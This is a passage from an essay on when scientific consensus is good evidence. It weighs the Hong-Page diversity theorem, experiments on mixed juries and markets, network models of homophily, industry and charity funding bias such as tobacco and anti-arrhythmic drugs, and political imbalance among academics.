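In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value, and the task is to find the highest value. An "agent" is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. For example, the agent 3, 7, 12 checks the point three places ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then checks seven places ahead from wherever it is, then twelve, then three again, and it stops when all three steps in a row fail to find a higher value. In a group, another agent takes over when one gets stuck,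 and the group stops when no agent can find a higher value.

Hong and Page ranked all 6,840 possible agents by the average value each reached alone, then compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. The random ten did better as a group.

Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result, and the agents she lists suggest why. Three of her ten best agents used the same step lengths (6, 10 and 17) in different orders, and all ten together used only ten of the twenty possible step lengths. Her sample group of random agents used nineteen. A group stops only at a point that none of its members' steps can improve on. The random group therefore stopped only at points at least as good as nineteen of the next twenty, while the best agents stopped at points at least as good as ten of them. In this case the more mixed group found better answers, and its agreement was also better evidence because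 more step lengths had failed to improve on the answer.

### The theorem and its critics

The theorem is more general. It concerns a finite set of possible answers, exactly one of which is best, and it has four main conditions:

- An agent never makes an answer worse, and gains nothing by trying twice in a row.
- Every agent fails to find the best answer from at least one starting point.
- For every answer except the best, at least one agent would move to a different answer.
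- One agent has a higher average score than any other.

*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four answers and three agents. The table shows where each agent stops for each starting point.

| Starting answer | Value | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
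| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Agent 1 is the best individual but gets stuck at b. Agent 2 can move from b to c, and Agent 1 can then move from c to d, so together they always find the best answer. Extra copies of Agent 1 would not help, because they would all get stuck at b.

Under the four conditions of Hong and Page's theorem, there are group sizes for which a randomly drawn group beats an equally large group of the best agents. Thompson illustrates the proof with a die whose six faces each stand for a different agent. A group of fifty chosen by throwing the die will almost certainly include all six agents, who together always find the best answer. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly produce the best agent at least fifty times, so the best fifty from those throws are all copies of that agent. Together they do no better than one copy, which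 by assumption sometimes fails.

She argues that, without the probability, the theorem reduces to the claim that a group that always succeeds does better than an individual who sometimes fails. The theorem also requires unlimited copies of each agent. Employers cannot copy job applicants, yet Page had offered the theorem as guidance for hiring two hundred people from a pool of thousands.

Thompson also found an error in the original theorem. If two answers have the same value, one agent may move from the first to the second and another may move back, which satisfies the third condition even though neither agent improves anything. The theorem therefore needs a further condition that no two answers have the same value. Romaniega found a second error. Hong and Page had said that this condition guarantees a single best agent when all starting points are equally likely, but two agents can still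 tie for best. If those two always find the best answer together, no random group can beat them.

He also criticises the assumption that copies are useless, since a real Einstein would make more progress with more time, and several Einsteins could divide the work. Using assumptions he considers more realistic, he proves a rival theorem in which ability matters more than diversity. He objects to using the original theorem to justify social policies it doesn't support, but he doesn't dismiss diversity.

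Romaniega goes too far, however, in saying that no group in his example can outperform Agent 1 without including it. Agents 2 and 3 together move from a to b to c, and reach an average value of 0.81 across the four starting points, compared with 0.75 for Agent 1. So even in this small example, two weaker agents can beat the best one if they get stuck in different places.

Most replies to Thompson have defended the simulation. Thompson attributes the simulation's result to randomness because groups with the maximum score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than a typical random group. But that measure compares lists position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different although they contain the same steps. A group of ten agents can get the maximum score with only ten different step lengths among them. Her result may therefore show that the measure is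 flawed, not that diversity didn't help.

According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups can have an advantage in models like this because agents with different methods explore in different directions and are less likely to get stuck in the same place, while the best individuals tend to use similar methods. Random groups are more varied than groups of experts only if the problem has many possible methods and many good but imperfect answers where a search can get stuck. This is a reasonable defence of the simulation, but it limits the advantage to problems of that kind. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier research finding that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems.

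Hong and Page's agents also all agree about which of two answers is better, an advantage that scientists often lack. Geneticists who disputed how to measure radiation damage had no such common scale, so a colleague with a new idea could not simply show them that it was an improvement. The model also does not represent sex or ethnicity. It supports including people who search differently, regardless of their sex or ethnicity.

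### Juries, student teams and traders

Experiments with people have more often looked at demographic differences. Samuel Sommers compared all-white mock juries with juries of four white and two black members. Kim reports in *Collective virtue epistemology and the value of identity diversity* that each jury watched a summary of a trial in which a black man was accused of sexually assaulting a white victim. Mixed juries deliberated longer, discussed a wider range of information and made fewer factual errors. White jurors in mixed groups also raised more facts and made fewer errors than white jurors in all-white groups, so the black jurors' contributions do not fully explain the difference.

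This is good evidence that being in a mixed group can change how people discuss a case. But we can't tell from measures of the discussion which jury was more likely to reach the right verdict. The defendant's race may also have made the jury's composition unusually important.

Katherine Phillips, who studied organisations, tested whether visible difference helps even when it is unrelated to the task. In one experiment with Denise Loyd, students worked in groups of three to choose which of several companies another firm should buy. The students identified with either the north or the south side of campus, and the researchers drew attention to this division. In some groups all three members came from the same side, while in others one came from the opposite side. In both kinds of group, one member of the majority side disagreed with the other two about the companies.

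Where members lived on campus changed how the groups behaved, even though it had no obvious bearing on which company to buy. Members of the majority were less surprised and irritated by a dissenter from their own side when someone from the other side was present. Dissenters also spoke with more confidence and persistence, and the mixed groups spent longer on the task. But Kim notes that none of this changed the groups' decisions, so in this case the livelier discussion did not lead to a sounder choice.

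In another experiment by Phillips and colleagues, however, racially mixed groups did significantly better than uniform ones at solving a murder mystery, an exercise with a correct answer. The two experiments are compatible, since better discussion can lead to a better answer only if members have useful information to share and the group's first answer could be improved.

Phillips's explanation is that people expect those who resemble them to agree with them, and so take less care than when they expect disagreement. In a study by Loyd and colleagues, participants about to join a mixed group prepared more thoroughly than those about to join a uniform one. People may also worry less about preserving harmony with someone unlike themselves, which leaves them freer to object.

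Sheen Levine and colleagues found a similar effect in a market. Peters (2021), in *Hidden figures*, describes how they randomly assigned people to ethnically uniform or mixed groups that traded fictional assets online. Traders knew whether their market was mixed, but could not see one another or tell who had made an offer. Prices in the mixed markets fitted the assets' true values 58 per cent better. In the uniform markets, even traders with good pricing skills tended to buy and sell above true value.

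This experiment bears more directly on agreement than the others. A market price partly reflects what traders collectively accept, and the researchers could check that judgment against the true value, which they knew. They concluded that traders in uniform markets placed too much trust in one another's decisions. If so, traders who knew their market was mixed were less likely to repeat one another's mistakes, so their errors were less correlated. But Peters points out that the experiment did not measure trust. Traders in mixed markets may have expected stronger competition, or assumed that the others knew things they did not.

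Other studies found less benefit, or none. Kim cites research in which adding demographic diversity made groups less creative when their tasks and goals were open-ended. Peters describes a study of 97 diverse teams, which found that discussing information thoroughly could do harm when members misjudged someone's competence because of gender stereotypes, since they then gave too much weight to less reliable contributions.

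### Teams of scientists

Scientists work together for much longer than students in an experiment do. According to Kim, Freeman and Huang's 2014 research on scientific papers found that ethnically diverse teams published in journals with higher impact factors and received more citations.

Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper, not whether it is true. Palmer's 1954 paper on stomach ulcers influenced its field for decades, although its conclusion was wrong. Mixed teams may also be cited more for social reasons. If researchers tend to cite people they know or resemble, a team whose members belong to several networks will have more people inclined to cite it. Successful laboratories may find it easier to recruit from many countries, in which case success would explain the diversity rather than the reverse. A better test would compare how often the findings of mixed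 and uniform teams hold up when other researchers repeat the work.

### The cost of knowing who differs

Peters argues that telling members of a research group about differences they cannot see, such as religion, politics or sexual orientation, can backfire, even if expecting disagreement makes people more careful. He distinguishes "partial detection", in which members know that their group is mixed but not who belongs to which category, from "specific detection", in which they also know who belongs to which category.

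He imagines a committee that brings together scientists who have not met before and who differ in hidden ways that are irrelevant to their task. If the committee tells them only that the group is politically mixed, they have reason to expect disagreement from anyone. If it tells them who is liberal and who is conservative, they may also start to favour their own side and dismiss what the other side says, and so lose information that the group gained by including both.

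The argument depends on how hostile the setting is. Peters thinks scientists often work under strong competition and have prejudices about one another. He cites studies in which both liberal and conservative researchers reported hostility towards colleagues with opposing politics. Prejudice between disciplines may have similar effects. In a survey, 449 earth scientists considered social scientists significantly less competent than natural scientists.

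Levine's markets support the claim that partial detection can be enough, because traders knew that their market was mixed but not whom they were dealing with. They also help answer a moral worry. The philosopher Daniel Steel and others have suggested that the benefits of visible difference may depend on stereotyping, as when white jurors assume that a black juror will think differently. The traders could not stereotype the particular people they dealt with, yet prices in the mixed markets were still more accurate.

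Nobody has yet tested the proposal on the kind of scientific group Peters describes. It may also be hard to carry out, since people reveal a lot about themselves by what they say and how they say it. A chemist might work with someone for years without learning how they vote, but two economists writing about taxes would probably learn each other's politics within days. Peters's argument also concerns only differences irrelevant to the task. Where politics affects how someone interprets the evidence, colleagues may need to know about it to find the assumption behind a conclusion. An outsider deciding whether to trust the group needs less detail, so the committee could publish how many members belonged to each category without naming them. This would preserve most of the benefit Peters wants.

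### Mixed communities that keep apart

Most experiments put participants in small groups for a short time. A scientific field is much larger, and its members choose whom to work with and whose papers to read. In *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry*, Fazelpour and Rubin use a computer model to study what happens when people associate mainly with others like themselves, a tendency called homophily.

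As in Wu's model of a marginalised group, people try to learn which of two options is better from their own trials and those of the people they are linked to. One option succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. In the main simulations, 40 people are split into two equal groups. Links between people may be random, or people may be up to eight times more likely to be linked to someone in their own group. The average number of links stays the same, so any difference in the results comes from who is linked to whom.

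Homophily by itself did no harm. Communities with homophilic links were about as likely as those with random links to settle on the better option in the long run, and they tended to do so faster. Both did better than a community in which everyone was linked to everyone else, because misleading early results spread too quickly there, as in Wu's model.

The results changed when Fazelpour and Rubin added pressure to conform. People no longer chose an option only because they expected it to succeed, but scored each one as follows:

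(1 − κ) × expected success rate + κ × share of neighbours who belong to one's own group and chose that option last time

Here κ is the strength of the pressure, and a person's neighbours are the people they are linked to. The formula reflects experiments that found people feel less pressure to conform when outsiders are present. If all ten of a woman's neighbours belong to her group and choose option A, the share for A is 1. If five of them belong to the other group, the share can be at most 0.5, whatever those five choose. Homophily removes this protection by filling her neighbourhood with members of her own group.

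The table shows the percentage of runs in which everyone ended up choosing the better option when κ was 0.004. In the second row, people trusted others according to how often they had made the same choices. In the third, they discounted evidence from the other group.

| Whom people trust | Random links | Own group twice as likely | Own group eight times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 89.9 | 79.7 | 60.0 |
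| People who have made similar choices | 93.9 | 85.4 | 63.1 |
| Mainly their own group | 84.0 | 61.8 | 45.5 |

When people both associated with their own group and distrusted the other, the groups often settled on different options. Trusting people who had made similar choices helped somewhat, probably because it led some people to listen to members of the other group. But in small communities without pressure to conform, with ten people and random links, the same kind of trust left the community divided in 32 per cent of runs, because people soon heard only from those who already agreed with them.

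The exact percentages don't apply directly to science, because the model's two options differ by only one success in a thousand, so even slight pressure can outweigh the evidence, and everyone in the model reasons perfectly apart from the effects of trust and conformity. The more useful result is that the same mixture of people can do well or badly depending on how they interact, which a list of a field's members does not reveal. In a related model, from *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), the best arrangement depended on how people differed. Mixing them worked best when they differed in ability, but when they differed in knowledge, keeping similar people together was better in the long run because it preserved more variety across the whole community.

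Separation between two groups may slow a field down but make any agreement between them better evidence, because neither is likely to have copied the other. An outsider would still need to check that members were free to say what they believed. Some runs of Fazelpour and Rubin's model ended with everyone choosing the same option even though some privately thought the other was better.

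## Funding and employers

Researchers who differ in sex, nationality and training may still depend on the same source of money. Boaz Miller uses such a case to argue that varied evidence cannot replace social diversity.

### A consensus that tobacco paid for

Miller imagines a scientific consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer. Epidemiologists find no significant correlation between the two, and other researchers find that cigarette smoke becomes less carcinogenic as it reacts in the open air. The studies do not seem to share any doubtful assumption, so an outsider who learns of the consensus has good reason to believe it. The outsider then discovers that tobacco companies supported all the studies, at least partly, directly or indirectly. Although the studies have not changed, knowledge is no longer the best explanation of the agreement. The companies may have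 rewarded leading researchers for reassuring results, which then persuaded everyone else.

Miller uses the tobacco case to answer an objection to his theory. The objection is that diversity might be useful only because varied people tend to supply evidence that rests on varied assumptions, in which case it no longer matters who produced the evidence once it is varied. He replies with the tobacco case because the convergence there may itself have a social cause.

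One sponsor could make different kinds of evidence support the same false conclusion. Suppose passive smoking is harmful, and each of three kinds of study has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly finding it harmless. If three unconnected teams run one study of each kind, the chance that all three find it harmless is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. But a sponsor could pay for ten studies of each kind and publish only those that find it harmless. The chance of getting at least one such study of every kind is then (1 − 0.8¹⁰)³, or about 0.71.

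This sponsor need not have broken Miller's second condition, which forbids suppressing contrary evidence. If a sponsor supports only researchers whose methods rarely detect harm, the contrary studies will never exist, so it has nothing to suppress. Miller is therefore right that an outsider has to look at the people behind the evidence as well as the evidence itself.

It is less clear that the case shows a need for diversity. Miller concludes that the consensus should include researchers from the private and public sectors, with different financial ties, and both smokers and non-smokers. But if all the researchers had worked for one public institute with nothing to gain from either answer, there would be no suspicion about tobacco money, even though their funding would be no more diverse. Adding tobacco-funded researchers to an independent group would make it more diverse, but their agreement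 would count for little if they would have called passive smoking harmless whatever the evidence showed. When the corrupting influence is known, it is enough that many of the researchers who agree are free of it.

Diversity is more useful against influences nobody has identified, such as an unsuspected bias at the public institute. It also lets outsiders check whether a suspected influence makes a difference, by comparing researchers who are exposed to it with those who are not.

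### What a sponsor predicts

The actual research on passive smoking allowed such a comparison. Official reviewers never reached the consensus that Miller imagines. In 1986 the US Surgeon General concluded that passive smoking causes lung cancer in adults, and the National Academy of Sciences drew similar conclusions at about the same time (National Cancer Institute 1999). Yet review articles continued to reach different conclusions.

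In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Twenty-nine of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco-industry affiliations concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 reviews by other authors. The remaining 67 reviews concluded that it was harmful.

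Barnes and Bero expressed the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94. Adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review lowered the ratio to 88.4. Affiliated authors found no harm in 94 per cent of their reviews, compared with 13 per cent for other authors. That makes them about seven times as likely to find no harm, not 88 times, as BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported. The odds ratio is imprecise because so few affiliated authors found harm. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, though even 16 would be a very large difference.

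These numbers don't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. In 1986 the statistician Peter Lee and his colleagues pooled the published studies and estimated that passive smoking raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 30 per cent. Lee (1986), in *Passive smoking*, defended their conclusion that any effect on the major smoking diseases was "at most small, and may not exist at all". The epidemiologists Peto and Doll (1986), in *Prof. Peto and Sir Richard Doll reply*, thought the same estimate was consistent with their own range of 20 to 50 per cent, and concluded that passive smoking must be assumed to cause some lung cancers. They complained that Lee's team had mentioned only biases that would exaggerate the risk, when bias could also understate it.

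In *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, a review of Lee's later book, Law (1993) called it misleading that the book did not disclose Lee's work as a consultant to the tobacco industry. Whether the industry's money led Lee to doubt the risk or the industry hired him because he already doubted it, a reader who did not know about the consultancy would have overestimated how much independent support his view had.

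Researchers have found a similar but much weaker pattern in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. There was too little evidence on harms to show a difference.

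The sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks such as how they allocated patients, and better on blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment. Cochrane concludes that the standard checks miss an industry bias. Part of the gap might instead arise because companies pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies, which promising products would not explain.

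Companies can influence results in many ways that such checks may miss. They can compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Sometimes they intervene directly. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, Philip Morris executives persuaded an author to change his conclusion that passive smoking was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. The final text called the role of passive smoking "less well established".

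### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

A sponsor can also change what a field believes without changing anyone's mind. Holman and Bruner (2017) call this industrial selection. Their paper, *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrates it with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors once prescribed widely because they believed the drugs would prevent deaths from heart disease.

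In the late 1970s researchers disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which would take years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker approach and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers whose methods suited the companies published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the quicker measure. A large trial then counted deaths and found in 1989 that the drugs greatly increased them. One estimate is that the drugs killed tens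 of thousands of people or more.

Morganroth had held his views before the companies approached him, so he could truthfully say that their money had not changed them. To check that selection alone could mislead a field, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding never affects what anyone believes or which treatment they test. Like Wu's model of a marginalised group, it adapts Kevin Zollman's earlier one. It works as follows:

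1. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug and withholding it. On average, patients do well 45 per cent of the time with the drug and 50 per cent without it.
2. Each researcher has a slightly different method of judging success, so some of them see the drug succeed more often than 45 per cent of the time. A few have methods that make it look better than no treatment.
3. In each round, researchers run between 50 and 100 trials of whichever option they think better. They then learn from their own results and their contacts' results, as in Wu's model.
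4. Occasionally a researcher leaves. The newcomer who takes the place copies the method of an existing researcher, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.
5. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the drug succeed more than 48 per cent of the time.

In a hypothetical group of twenty researchers, one has just left and the other nineteen run 75 trials each. If the company likes the methods of four of the nineteen, a newcomer has a 21 per cent chance of copying one of them. If the company pays for 100 more trials by each of the four, that chance rises to 38 per cent. The four then also produce 38 per cent of the data that their colleagues learn from. Each newcomer who copies one of them also qualifies for company money, so the advantage of the company's preferred methods grows.

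In the simulations, company money made researchers less likely to settle on the better option, and larger payments did more damage. The money had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select. A range of methods gives a sponsor more chance of finding someone whose honest work will suit it. This complicates the case for diversity as a protection against bias, although a range of methods also exposes hidden assumptions, which is why Longino and others value it.

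The model probably exaggerates how long such an error can last. Its simulated researchers never notice that their colleagues measure success differently, whereas cardiologists argued about how to measure it and eventually ran a trial that counted deaths. Several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial. Selection is likely to do more lasting harm where a decisive test would be slow, expensive or impossible.

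The company in the model also knows in advance whose methods favour its drug. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto 2023) instead models a company that has to learn this by funding researchers and watching their results. This company could still lead a field of 100 researchers away from the truth, and did so more easily when their methods varied more.

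### Public money, charities and universities

More public money can make the bias worse, as it did when Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that supported the most productive researchers. The agency funds anyone who runs more than 75 trials a round. A researcher who runs 60 would not qualify, but she would if the company funded 20 more. She then receives money from both, although the agency has no interest in the drug. Adding the agency helped only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity. Something similar may have happened with the heart drugs, since many researchers with industry money also held government grants.

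Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto object that a real agency often could not tell which work companies had paid for, because disclosures are unreliable. They suggest allocating some grants by lottery, usually among proposals that have passed a first check for quality. In their model, every simulated field reached the truth when the only funder chose at random. When a random funder worked alongside the company, a field's methods had to be more varied before the company could mislead it. These results support lotteries less than they seem to, because researchers in the model learn only from funded studies. With the company as sole funder, they see only work it has paid for, so almost any second funder might have helped. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not test an agency that funds on merit, and they say more modelling is needed before anyone adopts lotteries.

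The mechanism requires researchers with different methods, a system that rewards productivity, and a funder who prefers some approaches to others. The funder need not want profit, so it can be a government department or a charity. A charity that pays for most of the work in a small field, as a few foundations have done in AI safety, will naturally choose people who share its idea of the problem. Those people may be right, but their agreement is partly a result of the charity's choices. An outsider may find this harder to allow for than company money, because a charity's preferred answer may be less obvious than a tobacco firm's, and on many questions the charity may have none.

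Universities also select people, and if they appoint whoever has published most, they favour researchers with the most generous sponsors. Newcomers in Holman and Bruner's model do the same when they copy productive colleagues. A hundred professors at a hundred universities have different employers, but they may be much the same kind of person if all the universities hire by the same measure of success.

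### Many funders or opposed funders

Counting funders can be misleading because competitors may share an interest in the same result. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and British American Tobacco compete for customers, but all three stood to lose if people believed that passive smoking was dangerous, and each paid for research on it. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, describe how R.J. Reynolds originated and largely controlled a study of exposure to smoke in sixteen American cities. The study combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low.

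Having many sponsors adds little accuracy when the errors in their estimates are strongly correlated. If ten companies each sponsor an estimate of the same risk, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for the effective number of independent opinions shows that the ten together are only as accurate as 1.1 independent estimates.

Agreement between researchers is much more informative when their funders have opposed interests. A tobacco company would gain if people thought passive smoking was harmless, while a firm selling nicotine patches might gain if they thought it was dangerous. If researchers paid by each firm reach the same conclusion, neither firm's interest can explain why both did. The researchers' errors may even be negatively correlated. At a correlation of −0.5, the average of two estimates is as accurate as the average of four independent ones. Opposed funders also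 keep rival methods in use, because a researcher who loses one side's support may find support from the other.

Whether interests are opposed depends on the question. The same two firms might both prefer weak rules on publishing trial results, and their agreement about those rules would be little better than one firm's opinion. There may also be questions that neither firm wants studied.

Agreement between researchers with opposed funders is strong evidence, but their disagreement is only weak evidence that the science is unsettled, because some sponsors benefit from continued disagreement even if they do not win the argument. A chapter for the European Environment Agency describes the tobacco industry's main aim as generating controversy about the risks of its products.

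### What an outsider can check

An outsider can begin by asking who paid for the research, though the answer may be hard to find. Three quarters of the reviews that Barnes and Bero examined did not disclose their funding, and TranspariMED (2017) reports that medical journals often fail to enforce their own rules on disclosing a sponsor's role. The named funder may also be passing on another sponsor's money. According to *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*, British American Tobacco funded at least two projects on passive smoking through the Beijing Liver Foundation, a health charity, and used the foundation's website to promote studies it had paid for. Even when funding is disclosed, the sponsor's role may not be. The author who changed his conclusion about sudden infant death disclosed industry funding, but not how far Philip Morris had shaped the article.

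It also matters who could have published a contrary result. If a sponsor owns the data or can veto publication, a lack of published unfavourable results is weak evidence that none were found. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay US$3 billion to settle American charges, which included withholding safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia. The Conversation's *Remove industry bias from clinical trials before it’s too late* suggests that compulsory registration of trials has since made such concealment less likely. Registration lets outsiders compare the trials a company began with those it published, but it does not reveal trials that nobody would fund. It therefore also matters whether a researcher with unwelcome findings could get money elsewhere, as Winkle needed to when companies cancelled his contracts.

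Finally, an outsider can ask who hires the field's graduates. If most of them go to firms or agencies with the same interest, students have a reason to learn the methods those employers prefer, and teachers have a reason to teach them. Holman and Bruner quote three defenders of industry scientists who call it irrational to distrust researchers because of their employer. The defenders point out that government, industry and universities recruit from the same institutions, and often from the same laboratories. This is a reasonable defence of industry scientists' honesty, but the shared training also makes agreement between government and industry scientists weaker evidence.

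## Political uniformity in science

Scientists with different funders and employers may still vote the same way. Most American academics lean left, though the margin varies a good deal between disciplines. Critics argue that this shared leaning makes their agreement on politically sensitive questions less trustworthy.

### How academics lean

*How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?* (Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of American academics for Heterodox Academy, which promotes a wider range of viewpoints in universities. All but one found more people on the left than on the right. In studies since 2012, the ratio of liberals to conservatives ranged from 2:1 to 82:1, and the most rigorous studies tended to find the smallest imbalances. One of these, a survey of more than 20,000 academics in 2016–17, found that about 60 per cent were liberal or far left, 28 per cent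 were in the middle and 12 per cent were conservative. A 2022–23 survey in the same series gave similar figures, but too few institutions took part to represent the whole profession.

The table shows the number of registered Democrats per registered Republican in some of the disciplines that Langbert and Stevens studied in 2021. Their sample covered only tenured and tenure-track academics at top-ranked universities, according to Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi.

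| Discipline | Democrats per Republican |
|---|---|
| Anthropology | 42.2 |
| Sociology | 27 |
| English | 26.8 |
| Biology | 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 5.5 |
| Chemistry | 4.5 |
| Economics | 3 |

These ratios leave out everyone who belongs to neither party. *Do Faculty Affect Student Partisanship?* (Baum, Endara and Paulson, 2026) matched salary records from 33 leading state universities to voter files. At the average university, 41 per cent of academics were Democrats, 12 per cent were Republicans, 18 per cent had no party and 29 per cent did not appear as voters, some because they were not citizens. The share of Democrats ranged from 35 per cent in engineering to 63 per cent in history, though only 14 of the universities listed people's departments. Republicans made up 15 per cent or less of every field.

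Surveys can measure political views directly, but most people do not answer them. When the Cohen Center for Modern Jewish Studies at Brandeis University surveyed academics at 146 research universities in spring 2025, only 7 per cent replied. According to Shaw and Spitz Siddiqi, 83 per cent of respondents in the humanities placed themselves on the left, as did 68 per cent in the social sciences and 63 per cent in science and engineering. Conservatives may be less willing to respond. Researchers in an earlier study followed up people who had not replied and found them slightly more conservative than those who had.

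Studies of political donations give the most dramatic results. In a study for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, David Primo checked more than 100,000 academics against political donation records. According to the Washington Examiner's *College faculty are 'only slightly less left-leaning' than Bernie Sanders*, the academics who donated had an average ideology score of −1.02, close to the −1.14 of Sanders, a left-wing senator. Reason's *New Study Finds Average College Professor 'Only Slightly Less Left' Than Bernie Sanders* (2026) reports that the spread of scores among the middle half of donors has almost vanished, and concludes that unusually many professors now agree with one another.

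But donors are not typical. Baum and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the Democrats in their sample had donated, compared with 27 per cent of the Republicans. Counting only donors would therefore raise the sample's ratio of Democrats to Republicans from about 3.4 to about 5. Donation scores also reflect which candidates people support, and two professors who give to the same candidate may disagree about much else. The Cohen Center found that most academics were liberal but held a wide range of views on controversial issues.

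All these figures are for the United States, and other countries may differ.

### Assumptions that nobody disputes

*Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (Duarte, Crawford and colleagues, 2015) argues that one-sided politics harms social psychology in three ways. Political values enter the questions researchers ask and the measures they use. Researchers avoid topics that might embarrass their own side. They describe conservatives inaccurately. Colleagues who share their politics are unlikely to object to any of this. In the surveys the paper cites, 84 per cent of American academic psychologists were liberal and 8 per cent were conservative, whereas in the 1920s psychologists were as likely to report voting Republican as Democrat.

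Their most detailed example is a 2010 paper in which Irina Feygina and her colleagues set out to explain the "denial of environmental realities". The paper drew on system justification theory, which holds that people are motivated to defend the social order they live in. The researchers measured denial by asking participants whether they agreed with various statements. Participants who agreed that the Earth has plenty of natural resources if people learn to develop them were counted as denying that growth has limits. Those who disagreed that a major environmental catastrophe would come soon if things continued on their present course were counted as denying that an ecological crisis was possible.

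Duarte and colleagues reply that "plenty" does not mean "unlimited", and that someone can think a crisis possible without expecting one soon. They argue that the statements expressed environmentalist attitudes, not established facts, so disagreeing with them was not denial. A better test would be to show people a film of the sea rising around an island over several years and then ask whether the sea had risen. They recommend that researchers imagine the politics reversed to help them notice such mistakes. For example, if a conservative field published papers on "the denial of the benefits of church attendance", liberals would see at once what was wrong with the label.

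"Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science" goes too far in saying that a vague prediction can never be a fact, since vague predictions sometimes come true. But it is right that rejecting such a prediction should not be labelled denial of environmental realities, and this labelling mistake could easily spread. If twenty teams used the same questionnaire, they might all find that people who defend the social order deny environmental realities. Their agreement would depend on a wording mistake they had all taken from the questionnaire.

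The example does not show that only a conservative could have found the mistake. None of the critique's six authors is conservative, and one is liberal. They grant that liberals can do balanced work on political topics, and that most studies may be sound even in politically charged areas. They claim that a field with more non-liberals would correct its errors sooner.

Experiments on reviewers provide some support for this. In 1975 Stephen Abramowitz and his colleagues sent psychologists a manuscript comparing left-wing student activists with other students. The versions differed only in their result. More liberal reviewers thought the paper more publishable, and its statistics better, when the activists came out mentally healthier. Less liberal reviewers showed no such preference. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau 2026) describes a similar experiment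 in Norway, where researchers rated the design of a fictitious study more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left. The experimenters assigned the conclusions at random, so the difference in ratings is hard to attribute to anything other than the conclusions.

### One set of data, 71 teams

Borjas and Breznau examined whether politics also affects the results researchers produce by reanalysing an experiment from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, they said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

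The teams produced 1,253 estimates, most of them near zero. Positive estimates suggested that immigration increased support for social programmes, and negative ones that it reduced support. The average was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams was only 0.033, but it grew to 0.085 once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and disciplines. They describe this as equivalent to moving from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.02 to 0.15.

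About two thirds of the adjusted gap came from five choices about method. Teams had to decide, for example, whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by net arrivals each year, and whether to include every country in the data. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of choices that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive. Nobody knows whether they did so deliberately. Other participants, who saw a description of each team's method but not its results, gave the moderate teams the highest marks.

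In August 2026 the sociologists Auspurg and Brüderl challenged the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, arguing that it depends on a coding error that effectively removed 80 estimates from four teams. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the adjustment for discipline compares teams with similar disciplinary backgrounds, so a team in a category of its own has nothing to be compared with and drops out. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to bring the four teams back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, all of them Borjas and Breznau's own or close variants.

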